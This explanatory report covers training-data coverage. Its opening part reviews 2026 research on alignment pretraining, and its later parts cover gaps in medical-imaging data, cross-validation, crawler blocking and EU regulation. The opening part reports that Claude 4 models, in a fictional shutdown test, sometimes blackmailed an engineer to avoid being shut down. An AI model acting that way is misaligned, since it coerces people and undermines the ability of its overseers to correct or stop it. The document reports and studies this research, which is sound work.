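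*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues for showing a model the desired behaviour from the start, because values learned early may last longer. Tice and colleagues found only a small advantage in doing so. After later training, their models made harmful choices 13% of the time if good examples had been added throughout pretraining, and 15% of the time if they had been added only in the last 1%.

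### What a model does when its training offers no guidance

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why pretraining text can still matter after safety training. In one test with a fictional scenario, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Their safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no tasks in which a model uses software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go in pretraining text.

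In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Further training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories of admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues report that such improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. The pretraining text had apparently set the model's default behaviour in situations that the safety training didn't cover, and the new documents changed that default.

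Other experiments show a similar gap between conversations and tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes earlier Anthropic work in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chats but not when it carried out tasks. In another Anthropic experiment, models that read 41 million tokens of such documents before their safety training misbehaved less than models given only the safety training, at every amount of safety training tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

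### Why the results on conduct conflict

A larger test found much less benefit. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the documents that Tice and colleagues had written. The researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 models, on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad examples. They then trained it to reason through maths and coding problems, but gave it no safety training.

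On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the models still differed in the expected order, though by less. In more varied conversations, models trained on either set of documents behaved similarly to or better than those trained on neither. On step-by-step tasks, the models did not differ significantly on average. If the documents had simply set a default, the bad ones should have made behaviour worse. OpenAI suggests instead that both kinds drew the model's attention to questions of safety, which made good behaviour easier to learn.

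Differences in later training seem a more likely reason for the conflict than differences in size. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a shipping business in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by price. The largest model was trained first on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In later cases where the two led to different choices, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

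The researchers then changed 164 of those examples, or 2%, to favour the lowest price over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it could still recite the rules and endorsed them in conversation about as often as before. A few contrary examples had a similar effect on models of other sizes.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the documents. In a model with 26 billion parameters, the documents raised the share of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. This fits OpenAI's result, because OpenAI's models also went through reinforcement learning, but it doesn't explain why the improvements that Kutasov and colleagues measured persisted. Their documents described the intended character in detail, and their later training included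 safety examples that encouraged the same behaviour.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can make up for missing examples. They showed models documents covering all seven rules of the charter but gave fine-tuning examples for only five. The largest model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when they replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions.

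## How can a team find the relevant sources and test whether one is missing?

A team can find many gaps by listing what varies among the cases its model will handle, then counting how often each variation occurs in each source. It can also compare its data with a small sample from where the model will be used, and test the model on sources left out of training. These steps can still miss rare kinds of cases that nobody thought of.

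Suppose a team is building a skin-lesion classifier for rural clinics. A nurse photographs a mole with a phone and uses the classifier to help decide whether to send the patient to a dermatologist.

### Starting from the clinics

The team should describe the target population before it looks at any data, because a description based on the data will leave out whatever the data lack. It needs to list the factors that could change the photograph or the correct label:

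- Place: patients who work outdoors have more sun-damaged skin.
- Instrument: nurses use phones, while dermatologists often use a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light.
- Time: skin tans in summer, and clinics replace their phones.
- User: a nurse may stand further back than a dermatologist, or leave hair over the mole.
- Rarity: a few melanomas, a dangerous type of skin cancer, grow under a nail or on the sole of the foot.

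A team also needs to check how the labels were obtained. Hospitals confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, a laboratory examination of a tissue sample, but doctors usually order one only if a lesion looks suspicious. A collection of biopsied lesions will therefore contain few of the harmless spots that nurses see every day.

Much of this knowledge has to come from outside the data. The team could ask nurses which photographs go wrong and dermatologists which lesions mislead them. Clinic records can show how old the patients are and how common each diagnosis is.

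### A table of factors and sources

The team then lists every source it can think of, including those it can't use yet. In this example, three sources are ready to use, and a fourth is a cabinet of printed photographs that nobody has scanned:

| Photographs | International archive | City hospital | Remote-advice service | Regional hospital (prints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
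| Taken with a phone | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Taken by a nurse | 0 | 500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Dark skin | 200 | 900 | 0 | 300 |
| Last three years | 3,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Melanoma under a nail or on a sole | 60 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Confirmed by biopsy | 12,000 | 4,000 | 300 | 1,500 |

Every row has some photographs, but some combinations are missing. The team has 1,100 usable photographs of dark skin, but none were taken with a phone. All 4,000 phone photographs come from the remote-advice service, which has none of dark skin. Scanning the prints wouldn't fill this gap, because they didn't come from phones either.

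No team can collect data for every combination of values. Five factors with three values each have 243 combinations, but only 90 pairs of values from different factors. Models can sometimes handle new combinations of familiar values, so the team could start with the pairs that dermatologists expect to matter.

When a team tabulates real data by source and label, some cells can be empty. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) combined 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from five collections. One collection had no recordings of right bundle branch block, a common fault in how electrical signals travel through the heart, while another had 1,858. The researchers kept a diagnosis only if it occurred at least 50 times in at least four collections, which left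 17 of the original 30 labels.

The team can only count attributes that someone has recorded. If a source doesn't record skin tone, the team could label a random sample of a few hundred photographs by hand.

### A small sample from the place of use

The team could ask ten clinics to photograph the lesions of 30 patients each. The nurses should include every patient with a lesion until they reach 30, because they may pick the most interesting cases if they choose whom to photograph.

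If a certain kind of case makes up a share p of the target population, a random sample of n patients will miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 300 patients has a 5% chance of missing something that affects one patient in 100, and a 74% chance of missing something that affects one in 1,000. The risk is higher for anything that occurs at only a few clinics, because patients from the same clinic tend to be alike.

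Next, the team trains a classifier to distinguish these 300 photographs from 300 of its existing ones, using half of each set for training and half for testing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 300 test photographs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so a score of 55% would not clearly indicate a difference.

If the score is 95%, the team should look at the photographs that the classifier classified most confidently. The clinic photographs might show sun-damaged skin that the existing sources lack, or the hospital photographs might have a ruler beside the mole. The team can crop out the rulers and repeat the test to see what other differences remain. It can also run the test against each source separately to roughly rank the sources by how close they are to the clinics, much as Shen and colleagues ranked hospitals.

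Leinonen and colleagues used this kind of test on their five ECG collections. A network given each recording and the patient's age and sex identified the right collection 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest collection. A network given only the diagnoses scored 62.5%. The collections therefore differed in their mix of diseases, but even more in the recordings or the patients' ages and sexes.

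The test can't show whether a difference affects accuracy. It also misses differences in labelling, because the classifier uses only the photographs. For example, the remote-advice service might label lesions "suspicious" more readily than the clinics' dermatologists do, even if the photographs from the two sources look identical. To check for this, the team could have the same dermatologists label some photographs from each source.

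### Why ordinary cross-validation is too optimistic

Many teams estimate accuracy by k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data at random into k parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. If a team has pooled several sources, every part contains examples from all of them. The model can then score higher by recognising a hospital's camera or its usual rate of disease, which won't help at a new clinic.

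A leave-one-source-out test uses whole sources as the parts. The two methods estimate different quantities:

- Pooled cross-validation: accuracy on source i after training on all the sources, including i, averaged according to their size
- Leave-one-source-out: accuracy on source i after training on all the other sources, usually averaged equally

Leinonen and colleagues measured how well each method predicts performance at a new source. They set aside one ECG collection as the "new hospital" and used both methods on the other four to estimate a model's AUC. They then trained the model on all four, tested it on the fifth, and compared the result with the estimates. Each collection took a turn as the new hospital. The table shows how far the estimates were from the actual AUC, averaged over the diagnoses:

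| Model | Average error, pooled | Average error, leave-one-source-out | Typical size of error, pooled | Typical size of error, leave-one-source-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Pooled cross-validation overestimated the AUC for every type of model. Leave-one-source-out estimates were about right on average, but any single estimate could be far off. For the two neural networks, the typical error of leave-one-source-out estimates was only slightly smaller than that of pooled cross-validation.

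With only five test collections, the averages are also uncertain. For the residual network, the standard error of the leave-one-source-out average is about 0.06, so the true bias may not be close to zero. There is stronger evidence that pooled cross-validation is too optimistic, because other experiments gave similar results. When Leinonen and colleagues trained on a single collection, ordinary cross-validation overestimated the average AUC on other collections in 19 of 20 cases, by up to 0.13.

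Suppose the skin-lesion team gets an AUC of 0.92 from pooled cross-validation and these results from leave-one-source-out tests:

| Source left out | AUC on that source |
|---|---|
| International archive | 0.84 |
| City hospital | 0.86 |
| Remote-advice service | 0.71 |

The average is 0.80, but the lowest result, 0.71, is probably the most relevant, because the remote-advice service is the most similar to the clinics. But leaving that service out removes every phone photograph from the training data. The final model will have trained on those photographs, so it may score higher. Leinonen and colleagues warn that estimates can be too low for this reason when a team has only two or three sources.

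Three sources are also a small sample, however many photographs they contain. If the archive and the hospital use the same camera and refer patients to each other, they provide less independent evidence than two unrelated sources. Three of the five ECG collections, with over 70% of the recordings, came from China, so the results may not apply to hospitals in very different countries.

Leave-one-source-out tests can't detect a gap that all the sources share. For example, none of the three results above measures performance on phone photographs of dark skin.

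### Measuring what each source adds

The team can test a source directly by adding its data in steps, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 photographs, and measuring accuracy on the clinics' patients each time. If accuracy is still rising at the last step, more data from that source will probably help. If accuracy has levelled off, the money is better spent elsewhere. If it is falling, the team should give the source less weight or leave it out.

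This needs far more target data than the separation test, and the data need labels. If 5% of patients have skin cancer, a sample of 300 contains about 15 cases. An AUC of 0.80 would then have a margin of error of about 0.14, which is too large for a team to choose between most sources. With 3,000 patients and 150 cases, the margin is about 0.04. Testing all the models on the same patients and repeating each training run make comparisons more precise.

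The curves also depend on the order in which the team adds the sources. The city hospital's photographs may seem useless if the team adds them after the archive's, but only because the two sources contain similar cases.

Miao and Sankaran propose another test of whether the mix of sources matters at all. They train many models on random mixtures and look for a pattern in their accuracy on the target. In one simulation, the relationship between inputs and outputs changed over time, and the target was the most recent period. Mixtures with a larger share of recent data did better. When the relationship stayed constant, no mixture had a clear advantage.

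One summary of the result is how far the best mixture's weights are from equal weights, on average. This number can mislead because the best of many random mixtures will rarely have equal weights. With three sources, it would average about 0.20 even if the choice of mixture made no difference, and it can't exceed 0.44. The team should also compare the best mixture with an equal one on new target data.

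### Cost, privacy and licences

A relevant source may take too much time and work to add. According to Shen and colleagues, collaborations between medical institutions take years of planning. Differences in diagnostic coding add to the work. One of the five ECG collections used a different system of codes, so Leinonen and colleagues had to build a translation table with two cardiologists. That collection also had no label for a normal heart rhythm in patients with other abnormalities, so they used a model to predict it, which added some uncertain labels to the dataset.

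Privacy rules can keep medical photographs out of a dataset, particularly those showing faces or tattoos. They can also make gaps harder to find, because a team that isn't allowed to record ethnicity can't count patients by it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, recent amendments to the EU's AI Act give developers more room to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias.

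Licences can make a source available to one developer but not another. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, and linked this difference to licensing deals.

### Websites that block crawlers

Crawlers are programs that collect web pages automatically. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should avoid, with different rules for different crawlers. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl follows it, so a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler largely disappears from later crawls.

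The best-known study of these restrictions is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data come from. It examined about 14,000 web domains behind the text collections C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, using archived copies of each site's robots.txt file to track its rules from 2016 to April 2024.

The share of text in the three collections that came from sites fully blocking at least one major AI or archiving organisation rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. Among these sources, news sites changed the most, with nearly 45% of their text restricted.

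These figures overstate the loss for any one developer, because a site counts as restricted even if it blocks only one organisation. Among C4's largest sources, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, and those that blocked Common Crawl held 13.3%. Websites' terms of service were stricter and restricted the use of 45% of all the text in C4, but most crawlers don't follow them.

Newer studies cover more websites. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the million most visited websites and 3,668 news outlets. In *Who sets the consent signal?* (October 2026), Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in five countries and counted any machine-readable or written opt-out from AI training. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (October 2026), Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues checked 569 start-up companies. Their company sells measurements of how visible websites are to AI systems.

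| What researchers examined | Date | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sources in three text collections, by amount of text | April 2024 | 20–33% |
| Million most visited websites | September 2025 | 10.6% block OpenAI's training crawler |
| News outlets | September 2025 | 34.2% block OpenAI's training crawler |
| Websites in Germany | October 2026 | 0.7% opt out |
| Websites in the Czech Republic | October 2026 | 3.8% opt out |
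| Start-up companies | October 2026 | 3.2% block a training crawler |

The studies in the table measured different things, so the table is not evidence of a decline since 2024. Large, popular sites opt out far more often than small ones, so the restricted share of useful text can be much higher than the restricted share of websites.

One company's decision can remove many sources at once. Lawenda found that 78% of Czech opt-outs came from the default settings of Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Shoptet seems to have introduced them in a single update in August or September 2026.

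### A gap that only an outside list could reveal

Lawenda's study also shows how a team can detect missing sources. Most of its websites came from lists of domains that Common Crawl had recorded, but these lists leave out many sites that block its crawler, so a sample drawn from them underestimates how many sites Common Crawl misses.

Slovakia publishes a list of all its registered domains, so Lawenda could draw a random sample of 10,000 from it. Of the reachable sites, 4.30% opted out of AI training, compared with 2.94% of those on Common Crawl's list. A study based only on that list would have missed about a third of the opt-outs. Nearly all the difference came from sites that blocked Common Crawl by name.

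The skin-lesion team could use a register of all rural clinics in the same way. If the ten clinics that agreed to take photographs are larger than average or closer to a city, the sample probably misses some types of patient seen at the other clinics.

### What blocking does to the remaining data

Reputable news sites are more likely than unreliable ones to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual accuracy blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found 27 reputable news sites that had switched from explicitly allowing an AI crawler to blocking it completely, but only one misinformation site.

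There is some evidence that training data have changed as a result. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb and found that the share of text from highly factual news outlets had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%. Blocking may not be the only cause, since Common Crawl doesn't collect the same pages each time. Another measure of quality improved, as the share of FineWeb that an automatic classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

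Older datasets can still contain pages that crawlers can no longer collect. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of captioned images from Common Crawl, and found that some of its source sites now block Common Crawl's crawler. These sites probably added the block after the crawl. A team that uses the old copy may be ignoring the image owners' current wishes, but if it collects the data again, it will get a different dataset.

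### What standards and laws require

Developers who follow documentation standards write down much of what the skin-lesion team has worked out. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2018), proposes a list of questions for anyone who publishes a dataset. Some concern how the data were collected and what they should be used for. Others concern whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative and how that was checked.

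The STANDING Together recommendations, published in 2024, apply similar ideas to health data. They call for dataset makers to report which patient groups are missing or under-represented, and for developers who use the dataset to test their models on groups at risk of worse results.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, explain how well the data represent the intended patients, report performance for relevant subgroups, and keep test data independent of training data. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers usually take it into account because the agency decides whether they can sell their devices.

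The EU's AI Act will make some of these practices compulsory for high-risk systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must take into account the place and setting in which people will use the system. They must also examine where the data came from and identify gaps that would prevent compliance with the law.

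The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". It also allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirements when no single dataset does. That is sensible, but a combination can look balanced overall and still contain a shortcut if each source supplies only one label. A developer would need to look at each source separately to notice this.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including most medical devices. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only the one on quality management had appeared.

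The skin-lesion classifier would probably fall under the later date, but the rules for medical devices may change again. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's association of technical inspection companies warned that a reform of EU medical-device law could take such devices out of the AI Act.

### Does documentation improve models?

Several of the tests above depend on good records. A leave-one-source-out test requires a record of each photograph's source, and counting phone photographs requires a record of the camera.

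Documentation may also help people notice problems. In a 2021 experiment by Karen Boyd, machine-learning engineers who received a datasheet with their data were more likely to recognise ethical issues in it. But a team that notices a problem may still lack the money or data to fix it, and there seems to be no direct evidence that datasheets or similar documents make models more accurate in use.
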